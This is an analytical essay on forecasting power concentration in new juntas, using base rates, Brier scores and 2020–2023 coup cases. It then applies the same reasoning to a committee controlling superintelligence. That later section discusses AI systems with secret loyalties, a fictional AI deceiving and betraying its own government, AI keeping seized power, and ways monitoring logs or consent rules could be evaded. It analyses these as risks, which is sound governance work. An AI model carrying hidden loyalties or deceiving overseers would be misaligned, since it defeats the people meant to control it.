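It is better to forecast whether the first leader will gain measurable personal control over appointments, the security forces or the ruling party within three years of the seizure than whether power will narrow to one man, which is too vague to score. The 41 percent rate is based on the same measure of personal control.

The question also has to cover leaders who gain control and then fall. Captain Moussa Dadis Camara took power in Guinea in December 2008. Within about a year, according to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, he had purged officers, promoted loyal ones, created a paramilitary group and taken control of the security forces. He lost power soon afterwards, perhaps because he had moved so fast. A forecast that he would gain control within three years would have been right, even though he was no longer in control after three years. The estimates below count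 leaders like him as having gained control, as a cumulative incidence does.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster compares with the new one. A broad class contains many irrelevant cases, but a narrow one may contain too few to give a reliable rate. The rate for all 280 regimes is 41 percent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. For the 35 or so regimes that had a highly factionalised army and no inherited party, the rate is 55 percent, with a margin of about 16 points.

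One way to use both classes is to average them, giving the narrow class more weight the more cases it has:

Estimate = (n·r + k·R) / (n + k)

Here r is the rate in the narrow class, n is the number of cases in that class, and R is the overall rate. The forecaster chooses k, which is how many cases the overall rate counts as. Setting k to 40 suits a forecaster who expects the true rates for different kinds of group to differ from the overall rate by about eight percentage points.

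The reference class must depend only on facts available when the group seizes power. "Juntas led by strongmen" would be useless, because people usually call a leader a strongman only after he has gained control.

### Two worked forecasts

Suppose a captain and several lieutenants with no political party seize power in a country whose army has rival ethnic factions. In another country, a revolutionary party captures the capital after a ten-year war in which its commanders regularly obeyed the central committee.

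| Step | Junior officers | Revolutionary party |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar past regimes | About 35 | About 97 |
| Leaders who gained power early | 55% | 31% |
| After averaging with the overall rate | 48% | 34% |
| After allowing for early falls | 44% | 33% |
| After considering discipline | 44% | 25% |
| Reasonable range | 30–60% | 15–40% |

The table allows for early falls because the published rates may cover only leaders who lasted three years. It uses a 30 percent chance that they do. It is also based on the assumptions that half of the junior officers' leaders and four-fifths of the party leaders last that long, and that one in five of those who fall sooner have already gained control. If the published rates do exclude early falls, the officers' rate would be 34 percent (0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 20). Weighting the two possibilities gives 44 percent (0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 34). These inputs are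 guesses, but a forecaster can change any of them and see how much the answer moves.

The officers' forecast gets no further adjustment for their divided army, because the starting rate already includes it.

The party's forecast drops by another eight points because its reference class includes both loosely organised and disciplined parties. A larger reduction would be hard to defend, because Kim Il-sung started appointing loyalists soon after he took over in North Korea in 1948 and carried out a large purge two years later. Mao Zedong was slower, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda date his personal control of China's military to 1964, fifteen years after the revolution. A low three-year forecast is therefore weak evidence about a party's second decade in power.

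No published rate exists for unchecked one-man rule, and neither forecast covers it. If one in three early gains led to such rule, its probability would be about 15 percent for the officers and 8 percent for the party. The one in three is another guess, and the actual share may well differ between the two groups.

### Why the effects can't be multiplied

Treating each trait as a separate multiplier gives too high a forecast for the junior officers. Leaders with a highly factionalised army gained power 54 percent of the time, or 1.32 times the overall rate. Those without an inherited party did so 47 percent of the time, or 1.15 times the overall rate. Multiplying the overall rate of 41 percent by both gives 62 percent, seven points above the estimated rate for groups that had both traits.

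The product is too high because the traits overlap. About five in six of the regimes with a highly factionalised army also lacked an inherited party, so the 54 percent already reflects most of the effect of having no party, and multiplying counts that effect again. Adding two more traits that each raised the rate by 30 percent would take the officers' forecast to 105 percent, which is impossible.

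The same calculation in odds instead of percentages gives 60 percent. Using odds keeps the answer below 100 percent but doesn't remove the overlap. A regression that included both traits could separate their effects if there were enough cases of each combination. But only seven regimes had both an inherited party and a highly factionalised army, so the data can hardly show whether a party restrains the leader of a divided army as much as it restrains other leaders.

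Failed coups are estimated to raise the personalism index by about 0.06, but a forecaster can't multiply a probability by a change in the index. The forecaster also doesn't know on the first day whether a coup will fail, so it makes more sense to revise the forecast if one does.

### Military seizures from 2020 to 2023

The yearly scores end in 2010, so later juntas can serve as a small test. The test includes every country where soldiers overthrew a government between 2020 and 2023, which allows at least three years of observation for each. It excludes the Taliban, who won an insurgency in Afghanistan in 2021, and Chad, where Mahamat Déby took over that year after his father died, with the support of the same ruling group. Including Chad would probably add another leader who gained control.

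The codings in the table are informal judgements based on public events, not scores on the personalism index. The last column covers only the first three years. The columns before it also cover later events, up to the end of 2025 for Guinea, Gabon and Sudan and into 2026 for the rest.

| Seizure and leader | Original ruling body | Partners removed | Control of the security forces | Gained control within three years? |
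|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020: Goïta | Dissolved in 2021, but its leaders kept top posts | At least one lesser-known officer | Goïta, also defence minister since May 2026 | Probably |
| Myanmar, February 2021: Min Aung Hlaing | Replaced in 2025 | At least one general, imprisoned | A loyal successor as commander-in-chief | Unclear, because he began dominant |
| Guinea, September 2021: Doumbouya | Membership never fully public | Former armed forces chief, who died in custody | Doumbouya, backed by the special forces | Yes |
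| Sudan, October 2021: Burhan | Split | His deputy, who went to war with him | Two rival armies | No |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022: Damiba | Survived his fall | None clearly established | Lost to Traoré | No, he fell after eight months |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022: Traoré | Continued under him | Damiba, in the coup itself | Traoré and officers he trusts | Yes |
| Niger, July 2023: Tiani | Still governing | None clearly established | Tiani, with other coup leaders in key posts | Unclear |
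| Gabon, August 2023: Oligui Nguema | Gave way to an elected presidency in 2025 | None clearly established | Oligui Nguema, backed by the Republican Guard | Yes |

#### Mali

Colonel Assimi Goïta's group first appointed a retired officer, Bah N'Daw, as interim president. The same officers removed him in May 2021, in what the conflict research organisation Crisis Group calls a "coup within a coup", and Goïta became president. A year later the authorities arrested Colonel Amadou Keita over an alleged plot. Keita reportedly belonged to the group that took power in 2020, according to TRT World's *Mali 'arrests' colonel in connection with defeated coup bid*.

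Yet Goïta's most important partners still had power of their own when the three years ended. Sadio Camara ran the defence ministry and Malick Diaw led the appointed legislature. It is therefore fair to code Goïta as "probably" having increased his control, but not as having established one-man rule.

Much of the later change came after insurgents killed Camara, by then widely regarded as the regime's second man, in April 2026. Nobody has shown that Goïta brought about the killing. He then took over the defence ministry and appointed a new chief of the general staff (Africanews, *Mali's junta leader appoints new army chief of staff following attacks*, 2026). In late November he was still meeting the service chiefs as supreme commander (Hessoun, *Mali*, 2026).

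Goïta's gain fits both the idea that Camara could have organised a rebellion and the idea that he held a faction together, so it doesn't show which theory of narrowing is right. His death was also partly connected to the regime's internal politics, since the army said that some soldiers had helped plan the attacks.

Specialists also disagree about how far Goïta dominates. In allAfrica's *Mali's Military Leader Is Consolidating Power* (2026), the political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Hiba Naciri describe a shift from collective to personal rule. They point to three specialised military units with overlapping duties, which answer to the executive and make it harder for any one part of the army to move against Goïta. Thurston, in *How does Mali's President Assimi Goïta Survive?*, puts more weight on the original officers, who shared out the top posts from the start and have stayed united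 in public. He suggests that "Goïta" may sometimes be shorthand for arrangements that outsiders can't fully see.

Some of the evidence for personal rule concerns the junta's power over the population. Banning parties and postponing elections protects Goïta's partners as well as Goïta. So does the July 2025 law that gave him a five-year term, renewable without an election, although it also ties the office to him personally. The special units and the defence ministry are better evidence because they affect what other officers can do to him.

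He also acted against the wider officer corps. From August 2025 the authorities arrested two generals and dozens of other soldiers over an alleged coup plot, and allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that the soldiers had not gone on trial a year later. The arrests fit the finding that rulers purge officers after failed coups, but they came too late to count towards the three-year outcome.

#### Burkina Faso and Niger

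Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022. Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who belonged to the same movement, overthrew him eight months later. A study of current rulers would omit Damiba, even though cases like his lower the rate for all seizures.

According to Ben Hammou and Naciri, Traoré has given relatives and trusted allies important positions and has used alleged plots as a pretext for targeting military rivals. He counts as a leader who gained control, but it is debatable whether he is a first leader. If his coup began a new regime, a forecaster would start with the rates for first leaders from divided armies. If Damiba's regime continued under him, he was a later leader, and later leaders gain less than half as much control on average.

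In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tiani works from inside the presidential guard's compound. Ben Hammou and Naciri describe General Salifou Mody, the defence minister, and General Moussa Salaou Barmou, the armed forces chief, as trusted figures whom Tiani has placed around him. But both men were prominent in the 2023 coup, and Mody had commanded the armed forces before it. Their posts could be evidence that Tiani controls appointments, or he may have given them the posts in return for their support. It is safer to code the case as "unclear" until one of them leaves and somebody replaces him.

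#### Guinea and Gabon

Colonel Mamady Doumbouya led Guinea's special forces when he seized power in 2021. General Sadiba Koulibaly became head of the armed forces and was widely seen as the junta's second-in-command. Doumbouya's government later sent him to a diplomatic post in Cuba. In June 2024 a military court sentenced Koulibaly to prison for desertion, and he died in custody within days. Doumbouya won a presidential election in December 2025, although the junta had promised that its members wouldn't stand.

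General Brice Oligui Nguema moved against his partners less visibly in Gabon. He won the presidency in April 2025 under a new constitution that abolished the post of prime minister, then founded his own party. Creating a support party is one of the eight indicators used to calculate the personalism index, so he counts as having gained control even though there is no known purge.

#### Myanmar

Min Aung Hlaing had commanded Myanmar's armed forces for almost ten years before the 2021 coup. Like Suharto, he started with so much power that any increase is hard to measure. In 2023 a military court imprisoned Lieutenant General Moe Myint Tun, an original member of the ruling council, for corruption. This shows that Min Aung Hlaing could act against a senior colleague, but perhaps he could have done so in 2021 too.

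In March 2026 Min Aung Hlaing gave up command of the armed forces to become president, because the constitution doesn't let one person hold both posts. He risked losing control over promotions, but he passed the command to General Ye Win Oo, whom The Nation Thailand's *Min Aung Hlaing steps down as army chief* (2026) describes as a loyalist. Ye Win Oo had become army chief only shortly before, and hadn't attended the academy that produced many of the other senior officers. A commander with few allies of his own among the officers is a safer choice for the president, at least until that commander has promoted some officers himself.

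#### Sudan

General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan chaired Sudan's ruling council of soldiers and civilians when he removed the civilians in October 2021. His deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, led the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary with its own commanders and money. The army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023. Burhan dismissed Dagalo the next month but couldn't force him out, and Dagalo's side set up a rival government in 2025.

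The method of Geddes and colleagues would put Sudan among the less factionalised cases because a general led the seizure. A forecaster who knew that the country had two armies should have overruled that classification. The most likely result of such a deep split was perhaps a fight over who would rule alone, rather than one-man rule itself.

### How little eight cases can prove

On these codings, four of the eight leaders gained control within three years, two did not, and two cases are unclear, so the share is between 50 and 75 percent. The method used for the worked forecasts gives 44 percent for Traoré and about 41 percent for each of the others, so it predicts that three or four would gain control.

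That agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the same result could also arise from a much lower or higher true rate. If the cases were independent, four or more gains would occur 43 percent of the time at a true rate of 41 percent, and 10 percent of the time at a rate of 24 percent. At a rate of 70 percent, four or fewer would occur 19 percent of the time. The result also depends a good deal on how Niger and Myanmar are coded, since six or more gains would occur only about 6 percent of the time at a rate of 41 percent.

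The *Brier score* is a common way to grade forecasts:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If four of the eight leaders gained control, forecasting 41 percent for all of them scores 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time. If six did, it scores 0.303. The historical rate therefore does no better than a 50 percent forecast in these cases, but eight cases are too few to show that it does no better in general.

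The coups also influenced one another. Thurston argues that the juntas in Burkina Faso and Niger drew encouragement from Goïta's success in defying regional and Western pressure. All three governments turned away from France and towards Russia, and each could watch how the others treated rivals and elections. When cases share causes like these, they contain less information than the same number of independent ones. A rough correction is

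Effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the outcomes. If ρ were 0.3, eight cases would be worth about 2.6 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ here. It is probably higher between Mali and Niger than between Mali and Myanmar. The historical data have the same problem, since Soviet forces installed several party governments in Eastern Europe within a few years, and those governments faced similar pressure from Moscow.

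Hindsight could bias the codings. Anyone who knows that Doumbouya became president may see Koulibaly's posting to Cuba as part of a plan. A better test would have several coders independently apply the eight indicators, using only reports published before the third anniversary of each coup.

### Overlapping classes and changing times

Most new cases fit several reference classes. Traoré's junta, for example, was a military government, a group of relatively young officers, a regime fighting an insurgency and one of several linked Sahelian juntas. No formula determines which description matters most, so a forecaster can at best calculate the rate for several sensible classes and widen the forecast range if the rates differ. Choosing a class because its rate supports a preferred answer defeats the purpose of using base rates.

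The conditions behind the rates have also changed. Coups became rarer after the Cold War, then surged after 2020. Average personalism rose fairly steadily between 1950 and 2010 in the data that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use, which is a reason to adjust older rates upwards. But fewer inherited parties and more divided armies may explain part of that rise, so a forecaster who has already adjusted for those traits would count that part twice by adding a general upward trend.

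The rates here come mainly from military seizures and other takeovers of the last century, so they are a poor guide to elected leaders who dismantle democracy from within. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2023), in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen*, observe that most new autocracies in this century arise this way. Such a leader often brings a party built around himself and may dominate his allies before the dictatorship begins. The rates fit new juntas better. Two have formed since the test period ended, in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau a month later, and forecasts for both could be scored in late 2028.

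## What the rates can and cannot predict for a group controlling superintelligence

Every ruler in the historical data governed through other people, such as the soldiers who guarded him and the officials who collected his taxes. His colleagues could threaten him because some of those people might follow them instead. A small group that directed *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, might need very few such people, though its members could still distrust one another as much as the officers in any junta.

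Suppose a few company and government leaders jointly direct the world's most capable AI, and it obeys them. Either assumption could be false, but together they allow a direct comparison with the juntas. The historical rates apply to such a group only to the extent that the same causes would still operate.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a fictional forecast with two endings, describes a group like this. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that an American company called OpenBrain has a model that may be working against it. The government also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. In the ending where humans keep control, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and the company later shuts the model down. The President then closes the AI projects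 of five trailing American companies, sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain and brings their leaders into the project. The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world, but nobody tries. Some have scruples, while others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. OpenBrain's newer models also reason in readable English, which makes a hidden loyalty easier to detect. The committee then adopts three rules:

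- The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and principles.
- The AI should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of the other members' conversations with the AI, with help from staff and AI assistants.

The 2028 presidential election tests the rules. Members support different candidates, but none of them can get campaign advice in secret because the logs are shared. Enough members vote for a fair election that both sides get roughly equal help from the AI.

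*AI 2027* leaves open who rules in the end. The committee might surrender its power to Congress, or it might use the AI to end democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. Other members could outvote those who object, or win them over with a slightly larger share of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members would probably settle the struggle in 2028, before outsiders could see the result. *AI 2027* gives no probability that one member ends up in charge.

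The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues is useful here because it describes the members' rules and motives in enough detail to compare them with a junta's. But a story can't show how often anything happens, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much less grounded for the years after 2026.

Unlike a seizure group, the committee hasn't overthrown anyone. If it refused to give up power, it would resemble an elected government turning authoritarian more than a coup. The 41 percent rate for first leaders covers only groups that went on to rule as dictators, so it doesn't measure how likely the committee is to do so. The President also starts with command of the armed forces. Like Suharto, he might dominate from the first day, which would produce one-man rule without any narrowing.

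### Access to the AI as a source of power

The first leader of a junta gains an advantage because someone has to sign decrees and run the payroll, and his colleagues then depend on him for money and posts. A committee that directs an AI also needs a day-to-day manager. In *AI 2027*, the AI puts orders from project leaders above those from other staff, and formal orders from the committee above both. A project leader would therefore decide most questions that never come to a vote, such as which work gets computing power. Managing daily business would probably still help one member gain power over the rest, but control of the treasury would matter less than control of the AI's instructions, its training and other people's access to it.

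Privileged access to AI could also give one member of the group a greater advantage than control of a treasury would. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful capabilities. The paper focuses mainly on a small group taking power from everyone else, but each danger could also help one member of the group against the rest.

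If the AI had to obey the chief executive, he could order it to build a successor that was secretly loyal to him. That successor could build the next model in the same way. Human subordinates are less reliable, since a ruler has to choose them one at a time and any of them may later change his mind. If the training worked as intended, every copy of an AI would have the same loyalty.

The other members might find it easier to see what the leader is doing than Svolik's account assumes, because a member who used the AI to plot would leave a record that everyone could read. The logs wouldn't cover conversations in person, though. There would also be far too many logs to read without AI assistants, and relying on those assistants creates a new weakness.

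If four colonels have separate informants, each with a 60 percent chance of detecting a plot, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. If four committee members instead rely on copies of the same model, the copies may all detect the plot or all miss it, so the chance that all four miss it stays at 40 percent. If the plotter has tampered with the model, that chance is closer to 100 percent. Members would be safer with assistants from independent developers, but the merger in *AI 2027* leaves fewer such developers.

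### Removing a colleague by vote

The colonels can threaten Adan because they command tanks, but an executive from a merged company has only a vote, which counts only while the AI acts on it. The balance of power between members therefore depends on the AI's instructions, which somebody might be able to change within hours.

In the invented junta, each grab for power cut the chance of a successful rebellion by six percentage points, so the colonels had more than one opportunity to react. On the committee, the chance of removing an overreaching member could stay near 100 percent for years and then fall to almost zero once he had sole control of the AI. A gradual rise like the one in the average personalism score would then be a poor model, because a member would have either too little control to defy his colleagues or enough to ignore them.

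While the votes still work, however, members should find it easier to act against a leader than the colonels did, because losing a vote is safer than losing a gun battle. In the invented junta, loyalty to a leader who keeps the bargain is worth 6, a successful rebellion 10 and a failed one −10, so the colonels rebel only if their chance of success is above 80 percent. If a member who loses a vote loses only his seat and is left with 2 instead of −10, a chance above 50 percent is enough, which favours keeping power shared.

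In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an executive who tells himself that he must act before the President makes the AIs loyal to the President personally. The President reasons in much the same way about the unelected executive. Both might sincerely believe they were preventing a dictatorship. Luo's model shows how such expectations can be self-fulfilling in an ordinary junta. They would be harder to resist if a colleague could complete a takeover before anyone had time to respond.

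### Ruling without supporters

Historical rulers always depended on other people. Karimov could discard one regional network only while others supported him, and even a dictator at the top of the personalism index relies on bodyguards who could shoot him. This dependence limits how far power can narrow and forces the ruler to keep some people content.

AI could remove that limit. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It divides internal rebellions into two kinds. In the first, the regime's essential supporters, such as soldiers, rebel or stand aside. In the second, the rebels win even though those supporters fight for the regime. If loyal AI systems ran the army and police, the first kind couldn't happen. A big enough advantage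 in force would prevent the second.

A member who gained sole control of superintelligence would have no ruling coalition in the usual sense, because he wouldn't need anyone's support. *AI 2027* includes the possibility that he replaces even the loyalists who helped him take power. No ruler in the historical data could rule without supporters, so the data don't cover the most extreme outcome for a committee.

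Automation would also help him before he had control. He would need fewer human accomplices, so fewer people could lose their nerve and report him. Fear that an accomplice would do this is one reason nobody on the fictional committee acts.

The effect on purges is harder to predict. Goldring and Matthews argue that rulers spare many officers because they need them for protection. A ruler guarded by AI wouldn't need officers, so he would lose less by removing them. But colleagues without soldiers or votes would hardly threaten him, so he would also gain less by purging them and might leave them rich but powerless. It is therefore unclear whether he would purge a larger or smaller share of his ruling body than the 11 percent that first leaders purged.

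The historical evidence is most relevant while the group still needs thousands of engineers, soldiers and officials, because its members can appeal to them as members of past ruling groups did. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive when it sets up the committee, but gives up after employees protest. Employees could not protest like this if AI had already replaced almost all of them, so how long the evidence stays this relevant depends on how quickly AI replaces people.

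All of this depends on the AI being obedient. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* commented that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust it at a time when he can't easily use other humans to control it. If the AI has goals of its own, it could keep the power it took for him. No colonel plotting a coup ever faced that risk, and it might make a cautious plotter hold back.

### Fewer ways to lose power

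Insiders carried out about two-thirds of the unconstitutional removals that Svolik counted, and crowds, assassins and foreign armies carried out most of the rest. A ruler with a loyal automated army would have much less to fear from any of them, though foreign armies might still be dangerous if another country had comparable AI.

Rulers would still die of natural causes. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people didn't age. The gain is small because most dictators lose power in other ways first, and it would be much larger without those other dangers.

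As an invented example, suppose a ruler has an 8 percent chance of being overthrown each year and a 2 percent chance of dying. He would last ten years on average (1 / 0.10), twelve and a half if he could not die (1 / 0.08), and fifty if he could not be overthrown (1 / 0.02). If neither could happen, he would rule indefinitely.

Removing these exits would also change how often power narrows. Many historical leaders never dominated their colleagues because they fell first. Let d be the yearly chance that a leader who still shares power becomes dominant, and e the chance that he falls. A ruling group with advanced AI might also do something that no junta could, which is to make power-sharing permanent. Let s be the yearly chance of that, or of the group handing power back to the public for good. If these chances stay constant, the share of leaders who eventually dominate is

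d / (d + e + s)

| | d | e | s | Leaders who eventually dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junta | 4% | 12% | 0 | 25% |
| Nobody can remove the leader | 4% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Nobody can remove him, but sharing can become permanent | 4% | 0 | 12% | 25% |

Half of the leaders in the middle row would dominate within 17 years, although their yearly chance of doing so is no higher than in the junta. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state should eventually enter one.

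The historical data contain a good deal of information about d and e but none about s. The result depends heavily on s, which nobody has been able to observe. This is the strongest reason not to use the range from one in four to two in five for a group controlling superintelligence.

Mao's colleagues took back some of his power after the Great Leap Forward, though he later regained it. If the first person to gain sole control of superintelligence could keep it permanently, the rest of the group could never take any of that power back.

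### An AI that enforces the bargain

Members of a junta can't rely on one another's promises because no court can enforce them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. This could remove the enforcement problem at the centre of both Svolik's account and that of Geddes and colleagues.

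*AI 2027* gives an example of an agreement enforced by AI, though it is between two countries rather than members of one group. An American and a Chinese AI design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty. No later order or retraining is supposed to change that purpose. Both countries then replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AIs.

An AI enforcer could refuse any order to exclude a committee member without the consent the rules require. It could also stop a leader from dividing his colleagues. In the invented junta, Dorr and Elek couldn't win Casto back because he had no reason to believe they would pay him. If an AI guaranteed the payment, all four colonels could bargain as a bloc.

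But the same guarantee could help a smaller clique. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a ruling group with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stays together because if any two members expelled the third, the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. If an AI enforced a pact between the members with 3 and 4, they could safely expel the strongest member. The member with 3 would then get 43 percent of the spoils instead of 25, and the member with 4 would get 57 percent instead of 33.

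An AI that enforces agreements would protect whichever agreement came first. If the whole group made a binding pact while every member still had some power, later cliques couldn't break it. If a clique got access to the AI first, the AI would remove the fear that used to hold the group together. Neither case would have to end in one-man rule, since a clique's pact could protect its weaker members too.

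Members would also need to trust whoever built the enforcer. If an existing AI designs it and one member controls that AI, he could insert an exception for himself. In the fictional treaty, each country has its own AI, chips and inspectors, whereas members of a committee may share a single system. Even so, China's government is cheated because its AI is secretly disloyal. The AI agrees to betray China's leaders and tells them that they are getting an ordinary peace deal. A committee member who relied on a rival's system for technical advice could sign away his power just as easily.

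An agreement cannot cover every case, so its enforcer would have to interpret it. Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving AI minds that had learned the founders' intentions in detail and consulting fresh copies about hard cases. They are confident that such minds could be stored without errors, but less confident that AI systems would keep their values while learning new things. They also expect reaching an agreement to be a much bigger obstacle than paying for its enforcement.

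A committee with its own independent experts and computing power would be best able to set up a fair enforcer. The arrangement has to come early, while everyone's consent is still necessary, like the rules that officers adopt before choosing a leader.

### Requiring several members' consent

A simpler safeguard is to make the AI reject major orders unless several members approve them. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote an old email, made public in a lawsuit, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Requiring several approvals addresses this problem directly, because it doesn't depend on finding a leader who seems harmless.

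Suppose one member of a ten-person committee wants sole control and has a 30 percent chance of winning over each colleague, independently of the others. If the change needs six votes, he must persuade at least five of the other nine, which happens about 10 percent of the time. If it needs all ten, his chance is 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000.

Real members wouldn't decide independently, because a military crisis or a persuasive AI adviser that they all use could sway everyone at once. If all nine always decided alike, the chance would be 30 percent under both rules. Unanimity is most useful when members have separate sources of advice.

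A unanimity rule also protects whatever distribution of power the group starts with. If the chief executive already has special access to the AI when the committee adopts the rule, he can veto any attempt to take it away. It would be better for him to give up that access before the rule takes effect. Officers apply the same principle when they make a new leader retire from active duty.

Consent rules can fail if somebody can bypass the software that checks them. For example, a member who controlled the data centre's security staff might not need any votes. The number of people who could physically or technically override the system therefore matters at least as much as the number who must vote.

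### Sharing wealth and sharing rank

Superintelligence could make its controllers so rich that none of them would gain much by taking the others' shares. How much they would gain depends on how quickly extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer.

Suppose ten members split the wealth equally, and each values wealth x at x / (x + 1), which is always less than 1. One member considers a plot that would give him all the wealth if it succeeded and none if it failed.

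| Total wealth | Value of an equal share | Value of taking everything | Highest risk of failure he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9% |

In the richer group, even a plot with a 99 percent chance of success isn't worth the risk. But this result depends on the formula for how much a member values wealth. If he values every tenfold increase equally, taking everything is worth as much to him in a rich group as in a poor one, because it multiplies his share by ten in both. Abundance reduces the temptation only if each further tenfold increase is worth less to him than the last.

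Some ambitions may never be satisfied. A member who wants the whole future to follow his religion or political beliefs gains from every rival he removes, however rich he already is. Rank is also hard to share, since ten people can each own a planet but only one can have the final say over a question that affects them all. The group could divide some authority by subject or territory, as the two AIs in *AI 2027* divide the resources of space, but a rule against attacking one another would still have to bind everyone.

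Members may also act out of fear rather than greed, like the executive who fears that the President will act first. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention another fear, that people who broke the law on their way up could lose everything if power spread and superintelligent investigators examined their past. Abundance would do little to calm these fears and might make them worse, since members would have more to lose. However, it would let the group easily afford a generous guarantee for every member, which would help only if members could trust it.

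### Rivals outside the group

The committee in *AI 2027* controls the leading American project, and no other American company is close. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

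Close competition between projects could protect the members of each ruling group. When Adan bargained with his colonels separately, what he had to offer each of them fell towards what they could earn outside the government. A rival project that would take in an excluded executive, along with his knowledge and staff, raises what a leader has to offer him. Competition can also strengthen a leader, because a group that fears falling behind may let one person decide quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome of building AGI in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope with the changes. In that case, there might be no dominant group to take over.

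Other recent work is about how to prevent such a group from forming. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the *AI 2027* team sets out what it thinks should happen. In the plan, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, after a decade spent partly on spreading the technology's power widely and keeping developments reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the team, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that AI companies should be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Outside inspection of this kind could also help a committee, because its members would not have to rely on a colleague's assurance that nobody had tampered with the system.

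### Which findings carry over

Some of the historical results depend more than others on a ruler's need for other people. In the table, "direction" means that a condition should raise or lower the chance of narrowing as it did in the past, though the effect may be much larger or smaller.

| Historical finding | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| About 41 percent of first leaders gain personal control within three years | Probably, while votes and supporters still matter | Only as a rough guide, while the group depends on soldiers and officials |
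| Leaders with an inherited party gain control less often | Yes, because members who are used to acting together can resist together | No |
| First leaders gain control faster than their successors | Probably, since nobody has experience of sharing control of superintelligence | No |
| Leaders gain control after surviving a coup attempt | Probably, if the attempt exposes opponents | No |
| Rulers purge the military when officers are too weak to respond | Yes, for removing colleagues | No |
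| First leaders purged 11 percent of the members of their ruling bodies | Unclear | No |
| Insiders remove most of the dictators who lose power unconstitutionally | No, once AI controls the security forces | No |

Most of the useful results concern the members' ability to act together. A committee of former business rivals and politicians from different parties has rarely done this, which makes it more vulnerable to a takeover by one member than a group with long practice in resisting its leader. But its members know they disagree, so they may write stricter rules than old friends would.

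The three-year window is unlikely to fit a group controlling superintelligence. In the *AI 2027* story, the committee's internal struggle probably ends about a year after the committee is created. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to speed up the social and technological changes that shift power. But people would need time to build trust, hold meetings and lose patience with each other. Forecasters would do better to ask whether one member will gain control before AI replaces human guards and officials, rather than within a fixed number of years.

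The method used to forecast new juntas averages the rate in a narrow class of similar cases with the overall rate. No group has ever controlled superintelligence, so for such a group the method returns the overall rate, 41 percent, which contains no information about AI. The weight given to the overall rate for juntas was based on the assumption that true rates for different kinds of group differ from it by about eight percentage points. For a group with superintelligence, the difference could easily be 30 points or more in either direction, so 41 percent would be the middle of a very wide range.

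Direct guesses are no more precise. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives the AI Futures Project team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, which range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. The team thinks the chance is higher if small groups seizing power together are counted too. These estimates can't confirm or contradict the historical rates, because they include the chance that anyone seizes power at all, while the historical rates cover only what happens after a seizure.

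Tracking a real group of this kind would require new indicators, because most of those in the personalism index concern officers, parties and appointments. They might include whether one member can change the AI's training without the others, cut off their access, hide his own conversations from the shared logs, or command the systems that guard the data centres. A yearly index would also be too slow. The personalism index describes the situation each January 1, so if a member acquired all four powers in February, it would not record the change until the following January.
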